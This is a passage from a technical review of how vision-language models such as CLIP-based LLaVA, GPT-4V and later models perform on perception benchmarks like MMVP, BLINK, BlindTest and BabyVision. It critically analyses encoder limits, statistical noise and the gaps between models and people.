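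With 15 pairs each, the individual patterns are too small to support such strong conclusions. One pair moves a score by 6.7 points, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, advise against interpreting single categories for this reason. A model that guesses would score 33.3% or more on a given pattern about 31% of the time. CLIP's color score also falls from 53.3 to 20.0 in the version that takes larger images, and higher resolution is unlikely to make a model that much worse at colors. Viewpoint's place among the seven is doubtful, since three of the ten models reached 53.3 on it.

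The averages are more reliable because they cover 135 pairs. They don't always rise with model size. The best model, DFN, scores 39.3 with a fifth of EVA-02's parameters. Training data and method probably matter more.

### Do the encoder's errors carry over?

Tong and colleagues sorted the MMVP questions into the same nine patterns and calculated the correlation between each multimodal language model's scores and CLIP's across the patterns. It was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use a CLIP-type encoder. The researchers took this as evidence that the encoder's weaknesses carry over to the model built on it.

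However, each correlation is calculated from nine points, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.71 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Bard (0.79) and Gemini (0.72) correlated with CLIP about as strongly as InstructBLIP did, although Google had not disclosed their encoders. Both models may also have used an encoder like CLIP, or some patterns may be harder for any model. GPT-4V's correlation was only 0.31.

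Tong and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4V's errors came from the format of the questions. Swapping the two options changed its score from 38.7 to 40.3, and labeling them with numbers instead of letters changed it to 37.3, so a preference for the first option is unlikely to be the cause. These checks don't establish their conclusion that the encoder is at fault, because a language model that tends to answer that a butterfly's wings are "open" would do so in either order.

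### Adding a second encoder

If CLIP's encoder is the weak point, replacing or supplementing it should help. Tong and colleagues tried this with LLaVA. Their first method blends the patch vectors of the two encoders before the connector,

$$Z=\alpha\,Z_{\text{CLIP}}+(1-\alpha)\,Z_{\text{DINOv2}},$$

and retrains the model for each value of $\alpha$. They measured the side effects with the LLaVA benchmark, a test of how well a model follows instructions about an image:

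| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP pairs | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 25% | 7.9 | 79.4 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 62.5% | 15.0 | 76.4 |
| 75% | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 87.5% | 16.5 | 69.3 |
| 100% | 13.4 | 68.5 |

The MMVP score more than triples when the DINOv2 share is 75%, but the instruction-following score drops by six points. Both scores fall at higher shares. Even the best blend scores below 25% on MMVP, the rate expected from guessing.

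The second method keeps the two sets of vectors separate, and each encoder has its own connector. For each position in the image, the language model receives CLIP's vector and then DINOv2's, so it has twice as many image vectors to process. This raised the original LLaVA's score from 5.5 to 16.7 without hurting its ability to follow instructions (it scored 82.8 on that measure).

LLaVA-1.5 gained less. At the higher of two resolutions, its MMVP score rose from 24.7 to 31.3, which is ten more pairs. But its instruction-following score fell from 84.7 to 81.8, and its score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photos, fell from 61.3 to 58.7.

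MMVP can't show whether resolution matters, because the photos in the published dataset are only 224 pixels wide and enlarging them adds no detail. Tong and colleagues note that a higher resolution alone did not help, but they compared LLaVA's scores on these photos, which were 5.5 with 224-pixel input and 6.0 with 336-pixel input.

### Does the encoder lack the detail?

The diagnosis starts from the observation that CLIP gives two different photos nearly the same embedding. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that an embedding has one component for everything the two photos share, with value 0.987, and one for the direction the dog faces, with value +0.158 in one photo and −0.158 in the other. The cosine similarity is

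$$0.987^2-0.158^2\approx 0.95,$$

so the pair just about meets the threshold for being CLIP-blind. But anything that reads the second component alone can tell the photos apart every time. A high similarity shows that the difference occupies a small part of the vector, which is a lesser complaint than that the difference is missing.

*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) makes a related argument about comparing CLIP image embeddings in general. Two images with opposite labels may share so many other features that a high similarity is justified, and the task is then to find the axes that matter for the question.

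Models like LLaVA receive the patch vectors instead of this single embedding. Li, Koh and Du (2024) base their reply to Tong and colleagues on this difference in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (earlier titled *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*). They compared CLIP with three multimodal language models that use its vision encoder with unchanged weights. To test all four in the same way, they rewrote the MMVP questions as captions and had each model choose the photo that better fits each caption. For the multimodal models, they measured the match with VQAScore, the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the photo shows what the caption describes.

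| Model, all with the same vision encoder | MMVP pairs | MMVP-VLM pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 14.0 | 20.7 |
| Phi-3-V-3.8B | 30.7 | 31.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.0 | 49.6 |
| LLaMA-3-V-8B | 50.0 | 49.6 |

If the encoder had discarded the details, no language model could recover them, and all four should do equally badly. Li, Koh and Du conclude that the encoder often captures the information but that CLIP fails to extract it.

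I don't think the MMVP numbers alone settle this. Chance is 25% only if a model's choices for the two captions are independent. A model that can't tell which way the dog faces, but treats "left" and "right" as opposites, will get both captions right or both wrong, so it will pass half the pairs. A model that gives the two captions nearly the same embedding will choose the same photo for both and pass almost none. Part of the gap between 14.0 and 50.0 could therefore come from how the models treat the captions.

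What'sUp, a benchmark of photos of household objects in controlled positions, avoids this problem because it also reports how often a model picks the right caption for a single photo. CLIP chose correctly between "left of" and "right of" 49.0% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5 did so 96.6% of the time. A model can't reach 96.6% through consistency alone, so the encoder's output does contain the information, at least for left and right.

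Li, Koh and Du then looked for what LLaVA has that CLIP lacks, again using left and right in What'sUp:

- They retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only the encoder's summary vector as its image input, in place of all 576 patch vectors. Its accuracy on single photos fell from 84.5% to 44.2%, so the position of the objects reaches the model through the patch vectors.
- They fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder on LLaVA-1.5's training data, with added hard negatives that replace "on the left" with "on the right". CLIP's accuracy went from 49.0% to 50.5%, so the training data is not the explanation.
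- They converted LLaVA-1.5 into a model that outputs a single embedding for an image, as CLIP does. It scored 97.1% if it received the question along with the image, and 49.5% if it didn't.

The last result also held on MMVP, where the converted model got 30.0% of the pairs right with the question and 9.3% without it. A single vector can apparently hold the relevant detail if the model is given the question before it produces the vector, but CLIP encodes images without the question.

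*Eyes Wide Shut?* itself contains evidence that the encoder is only part of the problem. The original LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 both use CLIP's encoder with 576 patch vectors, yet they scored 6.0 and 24.7 on MMVP. The gain of almost 19 points came from a newer language model, a different connector and more varied training data. Adding DINOv2 to LLaVA-1.5 gained only 6.6 points. The original LLaVA also answered yes to nearly everything on POPE, so response biases like this may explain many of its failures on MMVP.

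Li, Koh and Du found a similar gain without changing the model at all. They used an existing method that makes the answer depend more on the image. At each step $t$ the model computes the log-probabilities of the next word twice, with the image ($l_c$) and without it ($l_u$). If it isn't already confident, the method adds a correction:

$$l_c+\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{e^{-\lambda t}}\,(l_c-l_u).$$

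Suppose LLaVA gives "left" a probability of 0.52 and "right" 0.48 when it has the photo and the question, but 0.70 and 0.30 when it has only the question. The photo makes "right" more likely, but not enough to change the answer. With $\lambda=0.15$, the value they used, the correction has a weight of 0.16 at $t=1$, which is enough to make "right" the more likely answer.

This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 25.3% to 31.3% of pairs under MMVP's ordinary scoring. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B had reached the same score with DINOv2's vectors added. So in some of the failures, the encoder's output contained the visual information needed to answer, but a language prior outweighed it.

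These results don't rule out the encoder as part of the cause. Adding DINOv2 did help, and none of the three models with CLIP's frozen encoder got more than half of the pairs right. CLIP's patch vectors may contain some details in a form that is hard to use and lack others entirely. Li, Koh and Du also tested only one encoder and limit their conclusion to it.

### Repairing the encoder

Other researchers have tried to improve CLIP's encoder after training. One approach has an image generator reconstruct a photo from CLIP's vectors, then uses the reconstruction errors to train the encoder to retain more detail. *Diffusion Feedback Helps CLIP See Better* (2024) reports a gain of about seven points on MMVP-VLM this way. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) reports a gain of 14.1 points, which would raise CLIP's score from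 about 19 to about 33. SigLIP, a model with a different contrastive loss, scored 37.8 in Tong and colleagues' original test without this extra training.

*Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trains CLIP to reproduce the similarities between images that DINOv2 computes, which improved CLIP's MMVP-VLM scores.

Wang and colleagues combine this idea with the ordinary contrastive loss and a penalty for drifting too far from the original CLIP. Their encoder scored 24.2 on MMVP-VLM, against 19.0 for an earlier method trained on the same data. The difference is about seven pairs, and 24.2 is still no better than guessing. When they put the new encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining the rest, the average score over eight benchmarks did not change. A better MMVP-VLM score therefore doesn't guarantee a better multimodal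 model, at least when the connector and language model haven't been retrained.

Training the whole model on suitable examples can also improve MMVP scores. *Img-Diff* (2024) describes a dataset of similar images that differ in one replaced object. After fine-tuning on it, the small model MGM-7B beat GPT-4V and Gemini on MMVP by up to 12 points.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Park and colleagues report scores for newer models both per question and per pair, so the human figure finally has something to stand next to:

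| Model | Questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 52.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on questions with marked image regions | 74.7 | 52.0 |
| PEARL, which reasons in internal vectors | 75.7 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5 | 87.7 | 77.3 |
| People | 95.7 | 91.4 to 95.7 |

GPT-5 got twice as many pairs right as GPT-4V had two years earlier, but it was still eight points behind people on single questions and at least 14 behind on pairs. The gap has probably narrowed since GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

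Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's score looks wrong. The model is newer than Qwen2.5-VL-7B and did well on Winoground, but here it scores close to chance on single questions. A problem with the test setup, such as answers that the scoring program could not read, seems more likely than an inability to see details like which way a dog is facing.

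## BLINK and BlindTest: judgments that are hard to put into words

Most MMVP questions are about details that a caption could easily mention, such as which way a dog faces. Other things are easy to see but much harder to describe. If someone circles a brick in a photo of a wall, a friend can find the same brick in a photo taken from another angle by comparing the two. A written description such as "a reddish brick near the left edge" would fit dozens of bricks.

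Captions seldom mention exact positions, the gap between two shapes, or how alike two images look, so CLIP's training does little to make its encoder keep this information. Two benchmarks from 2024 test such judgments. BLINK uses photos, often with marks drawn on them, and BlindTest uses simple drawings of lines, circles and squares.

### Fourteen vision tasks as multiple-choice questions

Computer-vision researchers have long built separate programs for separate tasks, such as estimating how far away each point in a photo is. In *BLINK* (2024), Fu, Hu and colleagues turned 14 tasks, mostly of this kind, into 3,807 multiple-choice questions. They argue that popular benchmarks mix perception with knowledge. One MMBench question, for example, is why a hummingbird is called ruby-throated. A vision-language model only has to recognize the bird, and its language component can supply the explanation.

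About half of the questions refer to a place in an image that would be awkward to name, so the researchers marked the images with circles for single points, boxes for objects and a black mask for a missing piece.

Most of BLINK's images and correct answers came from existing datasets, and the method for making wrong options varied by task. For object localization, a program randomly shifted the correct box around an object to make the wrong one. For the jigsaw task, a program cut a photo into nine tiles, showed three from the upper left corner, and offered two choices for the missing piece: the central tile, which was correct, and a random one.

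The table shows accuracy on the 1,906 test questions, with the tasks on which GPT-4o came closest to people at the top:

| Task | What the model has to decide | Chance | People | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art style | which of two paintings shares the style of a third | 50 | 95.3 | 78.6 | 82.9 |
| Forensics | which of four images is a real photo | 25 | 100 | 30.3 | 85.6 |
| Spatial relations | whether a statement such as "the laptop touches the teddy bear" is true | 50 | 98.3 | 72.0 | 76.9 |
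| Visual correspondence | which point is the same spot in another photo | 25 | 99.4 | 37.2 | 71.5 |
| Visual similarity | which of two images looks more like a third | 50 | 96.7 | 83.1 | 65.4 |
| Multi-view reasoning | whether the camera moved left or right between two frames | 50 | 92.5 | 58.7 | 60.2 |
| Relative depth | which of two points is closer to the camera | 50 | 99.2 | 58.9 | 64.5 |
| Jigsaw | which piece fits the gap | 50 | 99.0 | 62.7 | 58.0 |
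| Functional correspondence | which point on another tool serves the same purpose | 25 | 80.8 | 31.5 | 39.2 |
| Object localization | which of two boxes fits an object better | 50 | 98.0 | 50.4 | 56.0 |
| Counting | how many of something there are | 25 | 93.8 | 60.8 | 51.7 |
| IQ test | which image continues a pattern | 25 | 80.0 | 24.7 | 30.0 |
| Semantic correspondence | which point is the same part of a different object | 25 | 96.1 | 30.0 | 45.7 |
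| Relative reflectance | which of two surfaces is darker, ignoring the light | 33 | 95.1 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Average | | 38.1 | 94.6 | 51.3 | 59.0 |

Fu and colleagues report a human average of 95.7%, but that figure leaves out the IQ test, while the models' averages include it. With all 14 tasks, the human average is 94.6%, so GPT-4V was 43 points behind people instead of the reported 44.

BLINK's human baseline comes from two of its coauthors per task, who knew what each question was testing. Their agreement ranged from 80% to 99% across tasks and was lowest on art style and functional correspondence.

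Relative reflectance, the task with the largest gap between GPT-4o and people, requires separating the color of a surface from the light that falls on it. One question compares a point on a pillow in slight shadow with a point on a well-lit wooden headboard. The headboard has the darker surface, but GPT-4V chose the pillow.

### Working through a correspondence question

The visual correspondence task uses HPatches, a collection of photo series. Each series shows one scene from several viewpoints or in different light. For two photos of the same flat surface, a 3 × 3 matrix $H$, called a homography, maps any position $(x,y)$ in one photo to the matching position $(x',y')$ in the other:

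$$\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\\c\end{pmatrix}=H\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (x',y')=\left(\frac{a}{c},\frac{b}{c}\right).$$

Suppose the rows of $H$ are (1, 0.5, 50), (0, 1.2, 35) and (0, 0.0005, 1), and the program circles the point (400, 200) in the first photo. Then $a=550$, $b=275$ and $c=1.1$, so the same spot in the second photo is at $(a/c, b/c) = (500, 250)$. The program circles that point and three others, and labels them A to D in random order. Because the correct answer is calculated from $H$, no annotator has to find the matching point by eye.

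One of BLINK's questions shows a surface covered in colored squares. GPT-4V wrote that the circled point in the first photo was on a dark blue square, with light blue to its left and green above it. Of the four options, it chose D, which it described as a dark blue square with the same neighbors. The correct answer was C, which it had described as a point on a green square.

C and the original point are the same spot, so they can't be on squares of different colors, and GPT-4V must have described at least one of them incorrectly. Its method of looking for the point with matching surroundings was sound. In Dai and colleagues' terms, this is a perceptual failure.

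Fu and colleagues sorted 140 of GPT-4V's errors by cause, taking ten from each task. The model misjudged where a circle was in 20% of them, and read the image correctly but reasoned badly in 12.9%. Easy tasks count as much as hard ones in this sample, so these percentages don't describe GPT-4V's errors overall.

### How close to guessing the first models were

The best open model, LLaVA-1.6-34B, averaged 45.1%, and most smaller ones scored between 35% and 42%, compared with 38.1% for guessing. Scores on individual tasks suggest that several of these models didn't use the images at all. On visual similarity, nine of the 13 open models scored exactly 46.32%, or 63 of 136 questions. Nine models are unlikely to get the same number right by chance, but they would if they all chose the same option every time, such as the first.

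The input format may have lowered the open models' scores. Most of them accept only one image, so for tasks with several images, Fu and colleagues pasted the images side by side. When they did the same for GPT-4V, its accuracy fell from 37.2% to 25.0%, the chance level, on visual correspondence and from 83.1% to 71.3% on visual similarity.

### Replacing the image with a description

Fu and colleagues also tested whether BLINK requires looking at the image. They had GPT-4V describe each image in detail, including where the marks were, without knowing the question. A text-only version of GPT-4 then answered the question from the description.

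On MMBench, this approach scored 5.7 points higher than GPT-4V did when given the images. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, it scored 47.2%, 9.6 points lower than GPT-4V. On BLINK, it did no better than guessing.

The MMBench result is strong evidence that the benchmark requires little beyond recognizing what is in a picture. The BLINK result is less conclusive because GPT-4V, which wrote the descriptions, often misjudged where the circles were. A description that gave the distance to each circled point in meters would be enough to answer every question about relative depth. The test therefore shows that GPT-4V's descriptions leave out information needed to answer BLINK's questions, but other descriptions could include some of it.

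### Comparing with specialist programs

Programs built for a single task do much better. Fu and colleagues ran six comparisons on BLINK's validation questions, a separate half of the benchmark (accuracy in percent):

| Task | Specialist program | Specialist | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | Depth Anything | 97.6 | 59.7 | 74.2 |
| Visual correspondence | DIFT | 96.5 | 33.7 | 75.0 |
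| Multi-view reasoning | LoFTR | 90.2 | 55.6 | 59.4 |
| Relative reflectance | Ordinal Shading | 77.6 | 38.8 | 37.3 |
| Semantic correspondence | DIFT | 71.2 | 28.8 | 54.0 |
| Forensics | DIRE | 68.9 | 34.1 | 79.5 |

Depth Anything estimates the depth of every pixel, so it can answer a question about depth by comparing two numbers. Its score shows that the photos contain enough information to answer nearly all of these questions. Fu and colleagues suggest training multimodal models to imitate such programs. However, GPT-4o beat the specialist program on forensics two months after the researchers tested GPT-4V, so some of the gap closed quickly anyway.

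### Changing the marks

The marks affect the scores. Fu and colleagues tried red and gray circles with radii of 5, 10 and 15 pixels on 100 questions from each of three tasks. GPT-4V did better with red than with gray on all three, but the best size depended on the task, so they chose 10 pixels, which worked best on average.

Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, tested this on nine newer models with 16 alternative styles of mark. The default was a small red circle with its label above. Here are some of the results on BLINK's relative depth task:

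| Model | Default | Squares instead of circles | Larger labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.4 | 90.6 | 85.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.6 | 76.5 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 84.7 | 76.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.5 | 63.5 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.3 | 77.6 | 71.8 |

With larger labels, InternVL3-8B, a small open model, ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feng and colleagues present this as a way to manipulate a leaderboard, but the two models apparently differ by one question out of 85, since all the scores are multiples of 1/85. InternVL3-8B answers 11 fewer questions correctly when squares replace circles, and that drop is harder to dismiss.

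Much of the movement in the rankings comes from the small number of questions. At 77% accuracy on 85 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about nine points either way, and most of the models in the table fall within that range. Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from a larger pool of similar questions, and the ranking changed considerably from set to set even though the mark for each answer stayed the same.

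To separate the effect of the marks from this noise, they compared each model's accuracy on the same questions with two styles of mark. They resampled the questions many times and called a difference significant if the middle 95% of the resampled differences excluded zero. For every model, at least one style made a significant difference. That alone is weak evidence, because with 16 independent comparisons at this threshold, a model unaffected by mark style would still have at least one significant result 56% of the time. But the largest changes reached 21 points on their bigger test sets, which is far too large to be due to chance.

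Saving the images with stronger JPEG compression, a change people can barely see, also reordered the models on BLINK's depth task. The same change swapped the ranks of only one pair of models on MME, which depends more on recognizing things. Feng and colleagues recommend averaging over several kinds of mark and treating models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied. Their benchmark, VPBench, has 35,088 marked images for depth and semantic correspondence.

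### BlindTest: seven tasks with drawn shapes

When a model fails on a photo, it may be because it didn't recognize an object or understand the scene. BlindTest removes both possibilities by using simple shapes drawn by programs. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, modelled the tests on an optometrist's eye exam. They didn't use real eye charts because GPT-4o already read them very well, and because models may have seen them in training.

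The seven tasks are:

1. Count how often two lines cross (0, 1 or 2 times). Each line has two straight segments.
2. Say whether two filled circles touch or overlap. The gap ranges from half a diameter to an overlap of a quarter of a diameter.
3. Name the letter inside a red oval drawn on a word. The words are "Acknowledgement", "Subdermatoglyphic" and a random string.
4. Count five to nine interlocking circles, arranged in two rows like the Olympic rings, or the same number of pentagons.
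5. Count two to five squares, each inside the next.
6. Count the rows and columns of a grid.
7. Count the single-colored paths between two stations on a simplified subway map.

The researchers asked every question in two wordings and varied the image size or line thickness. They tested four models (accuracy in percent):

| Task | Chance | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
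|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line crossings | 33.3 | 41.6 | 66.9 | 43.4 | 75.4 |
| Two circles | 50.0 | 75.9 | 93.6 | 86.5 | 90.8 |
| Circled letter | 5.8 | 74.2 | 83.3 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| Interlocking circles | 20.0 | 41.3 | 20.3 | 29.8 | 66.5 |
| Interlocking pentagons | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 1.9 | 77.7 |
| Nested squares | 25.0 | 55.8 | 87.1 | 65.0 | 92.1 |
| Grid | 4.6 | 39.6 | 39.4 | 36.2 | 74.3 |
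| Subway paths | 33.3 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 | 58.2 |
| Average | 24.0 | 50.2 | 58.5 | 45.7 | 77.8 |

The average covers eight scores because it counts circles and pentagons separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 77.84% is from a later version of the paper. In an earlier version, from July 2024, the best average was 74.94%.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues compare these results with an expected human score of 100%, which they did not measure. People would certainly do well, but probably not perfectly. In the smallest drawings, the two circles are 55 pixels wide and the narrowest gap is less than three pixels. It is also debatable whether two circles that touch at a single point "overlap". Someone working through hundreds of grids would miscount a few.

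The size of the models' failures matters more than the exact human figure. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) objected to the word "blind" in the title, arguing that failures on particular tasks don't justify such a sweeping claim. The results support him, since all four models could read the words and most could tell two circles apart well above chance.

### Shapes that are close together

The models could read each word correctly even with a red oval drawn over it, but they often named a letter next to the circled one. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspected that the models struggled because the shapes were close together, rather than because the questions were badly worded or too unfamiliar. To test this, they redrew the images with more space between the shapes and kept the questions the same.

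With three extra spaces between the letters, Claude 3 Sonnet gained 21 points, GPT-4o gained 13, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 95%. Its remaining errors were mostly of a different kind, such as reading the letter "a" and the oval around it as "@", or reading "q" as "g". When the shapes no longer overlapped, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's counting accuracy rose to 100%, from 66% for circles and 78% for pentagons. These gains show that the models understood the questions.

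Subway maps whose paths had fewer turns raised accuracy by 30 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 2 for GPT-4o. On the original maps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 93% with one path between the stations to 58% with two and 23% with three.

The closeness of the shapes doesn't explain every failure. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted six or more circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time, and spreading the circles out did not consistently help. A model that answers "five" for every picture gets 20% right, almost exactly Gemini's score. The Olympic logo has five rings, so Gemini seems to be relying on expectation, as models did when they counted four legs on a five-legged puma. Pentagons resemble the logo less closely, and the models answered "five" less often for them.

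The grid results also depend on familiarity. The models counted rows and columns correctly in 34% of empty grids. Writing a random word in every cell raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26% to 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 60% to 89%. The lines were the same, but tables with text are far more common than empty ones. The words may also have helped directly, because a model can count words instead of cells.

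### What the vision encoder had registered

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues proposed that these failures occur because the vision encoder processes the image before the model has seen the question, so the encoder can't look more closely at the gap between two circles. But the results of their probes suggest a different cause.

They used two small open models. Phi-3.5 has CLIP's vision encoder, and LLaVA-OneVision-S has SigLIP's. For each drawing they averaged the encoder's patch vectors $z_1,\dots,z_N$ into one vector $\bar z$ and trained a probe on it. For the two-circle task, the probe estimates

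$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\bar z+b)}},$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the only numbers that training adjusts. The encoder stays unchanged. The probe learned from 8,880 drawings of circles or 4,410 of lines, and the researchers tested it on others (accuracy in percent):

| | Lines, Phi-3.5 | Lines, LLaVA-OneVision-S | Circles, Phi-3.5 | Circles, LLaVA-OneVision-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 99.5 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
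| Probe after the connector | 99.6 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| The model's own answer | 33.1 | 37.8 | 73.2 | 83.6 |

Both models did about as well as random guessing on the line questions, but a simple readout of the vectors their language models received was almost always right. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues conclude that the language model has the information but fails to turn it into the right words.

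The probe had an advantage, though. It was trained on thousands of labelled drawings of exactly this kind, solely to find the direction in the vectors that separates overlapping circles from non-overlapping ones. The language model had to answer without such practice. A probe trained on circles that barely overlapped or barely missed each other was also right about circles farther apart, but training on the easier drawings did not prepare it for close ones. The vectors therefore contain the information, but a model has to learn how to extract it.

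The probes covered only two of the seven tasks and two of the smallest models. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues assume that larger models' encoders hold at least as much information. A comparison of two versions of LLaVA-OneVision supports their emphasis on the language model. Both use the same vision encoder, but the version with a 72-billion-parameter language model averaged 45.9% on BlindTest, against 18.8% for the one with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model.

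Longer reasoning did not help at the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 72.8% on a version of the benchmark, and the variant that reasons before answering averaged 71.6%. Giving models two worked examples or asking them to reason step by step did not help either.

### BLINK and BlindTest scores since 2024

The best recent models have almost solved BlindTest, but BLINK still separates them from people. The 2026 scores below are from *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), which compares ByteDance's Seed2.0 models with competitors:

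| Model | BLINK | BlindTest | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 59.0 | 50.2 | Fu and colleagues; Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | | 77.8 | Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 68.1 | 77.2 | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 70.3 | 84.2 | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 77.1 | 97.5 | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |
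| Seed2.0 Pro (2026) | 79.5 | 98.6 | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |
| People | 94.6 | 100 (expected, not measured) | Fu and colleagues; Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored no higher on BlindTest than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about a year and a half earlier, although it was far stronger in other respects. The test conditions may have differed, but better general ability evidently doesn't automatically improve this skill. Seed2.0 Mini, the smallest model in its family, scored 93.1%, well above the much larger Claude Opus 4.5.

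Training data may explain part of this. A program can draw any number of pictures like BlindTest's and label each with the right answer, so developers can easily make training data for it, though it is unclear which of them did. A model trained on such drawings could do well on BlindTest without getting better at similar judgments in photos. BLINK is harder to train for in this way because many of its tasks need photos that people have annotated.

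Gemini 3 Pro and Seed2.0 Pro have closed about 70% of the gap between chance (38.1%) and human accuracy (94.6%) on BLINK, compared with 37% for GPT-4o. Models have also improved at judging relative depth. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout scored 89.4% on this task and GPT-4o scored 71.8%.

Other tasks must still be much harder for models than for people. If Seed2.0 Pro matched people on relative depth and on the four tasks where GPT-4o had come closest to them (art style, forensics, spatial relations and visual correspondence), it would have to score about 69% on the remaining nine tasks to average 79.5%. People average 92% on those nine. The largest gaps are most likely in relative reflectance, semantic correspondence and the IQ test, where GPT-4o was at least 50 points behind people. Newer benchmarks such as *BLINK-Twice* (2025) combine perception with reasoning, so one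 glance at the image is no longer enough.

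## How the gap between models and people is measured, and how wide it is in 2026

The best models are still 15 points behind people on BLINK, and newer benchmarks show larger gaps. The best model score listed for BabyVision is 26 points below the adult score, and on Humanity's Sixth Sense the best model is almost 40 points behind people. Part of the gap reflects real weakness in the models, and part comes from how researchers choose the questions, test people and score the answers.

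### The newest benchmarks

For *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 puzzles like those in books for young children, such as following a tangled line to its end or counting the blocks in a pile. They started with about 100 example images and searched the web for similar ones, and annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each suitable image. Two experts had to agree on the answer before a question was included. Only 135 questions are multiple choice, so random guessing would score about 9% if each of these has four options, compared with 38% on BLINK.

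Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, wrote 2,876 short-answer questions on seven kinds of visual task, including reading text, interpreting charts and counting. One question is how many eggs three trays can hold. Each candidate question had to pass five checks:

1. The wording makes clear what to look for and how to write the answer.
2. There is only one correct answer.
3. The image alone supports that answer, without specialist knowledge.
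4. Three adults, who do not see any model's answers, each get it right.
5. Nobody can work out the answer from the text without the image.

The tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* concern what a scene implies. Its 288 image tasks and 234 video tasks include judging whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars and explaining why someone in a video stops running after a bus. To test inference rather than eyesight, reviewers rejected any question that a sharp close-up of the right spot would answer. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of poor perception than a low score on BabyVision.

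*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses 235 questions from students in a graduate AI course, who had to find problems that look easy to people but that leading chatbots got wrong. Most of the questions involve only text or require the model to draw a picture. About 43 give the model an image and require a written answer. On those, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 66.9%.

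Several models took both HumanSightBench and Humanity's Sixth Sense (scores in percent):

| Model | HumanSightBench | Humanity's Sixth Sense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.9 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.2 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.2 | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | 44.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | | 41.6 |
| People | not measured | 93.1 |

Qwen3.8-Max is within two points of GPT-6 Astra on the first benchmark and 20 points behind on the second. The benchmarks also use different scoring rules, as HumanSightBench counts a question as solved if any of a model's three tries is right, while Humanity's Sixth Sense scores a single try.

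GPT-6 Astra's score on Humanity's Sixth Sense fell from 53.6% to 6.6% without the images, and most of what remained came from lucky guesses between two options.

### What the models get wrong

BabyVision has 22 types of puzzle. The table shows some of them, with the scores that three models had when Chen and colleagues published the benchmark in January 2026:

| Puzzle | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
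|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the blocks in a 3D pile | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| Find two identical patterns among similar ones | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Match things joined by tangled lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |
| Find the way through a maze | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 8.3 |
| Match a cube to its unfolded form | 77.8 | 41.7 | 37.5 | 8.3 |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 19.1 |
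| All 22 types | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was two points behind GPT-5.2 on BLINK but 20 points behind here, so a two-point difference on one benchmark is evidently a poor guide to how two models compare on another set of visual tasks.

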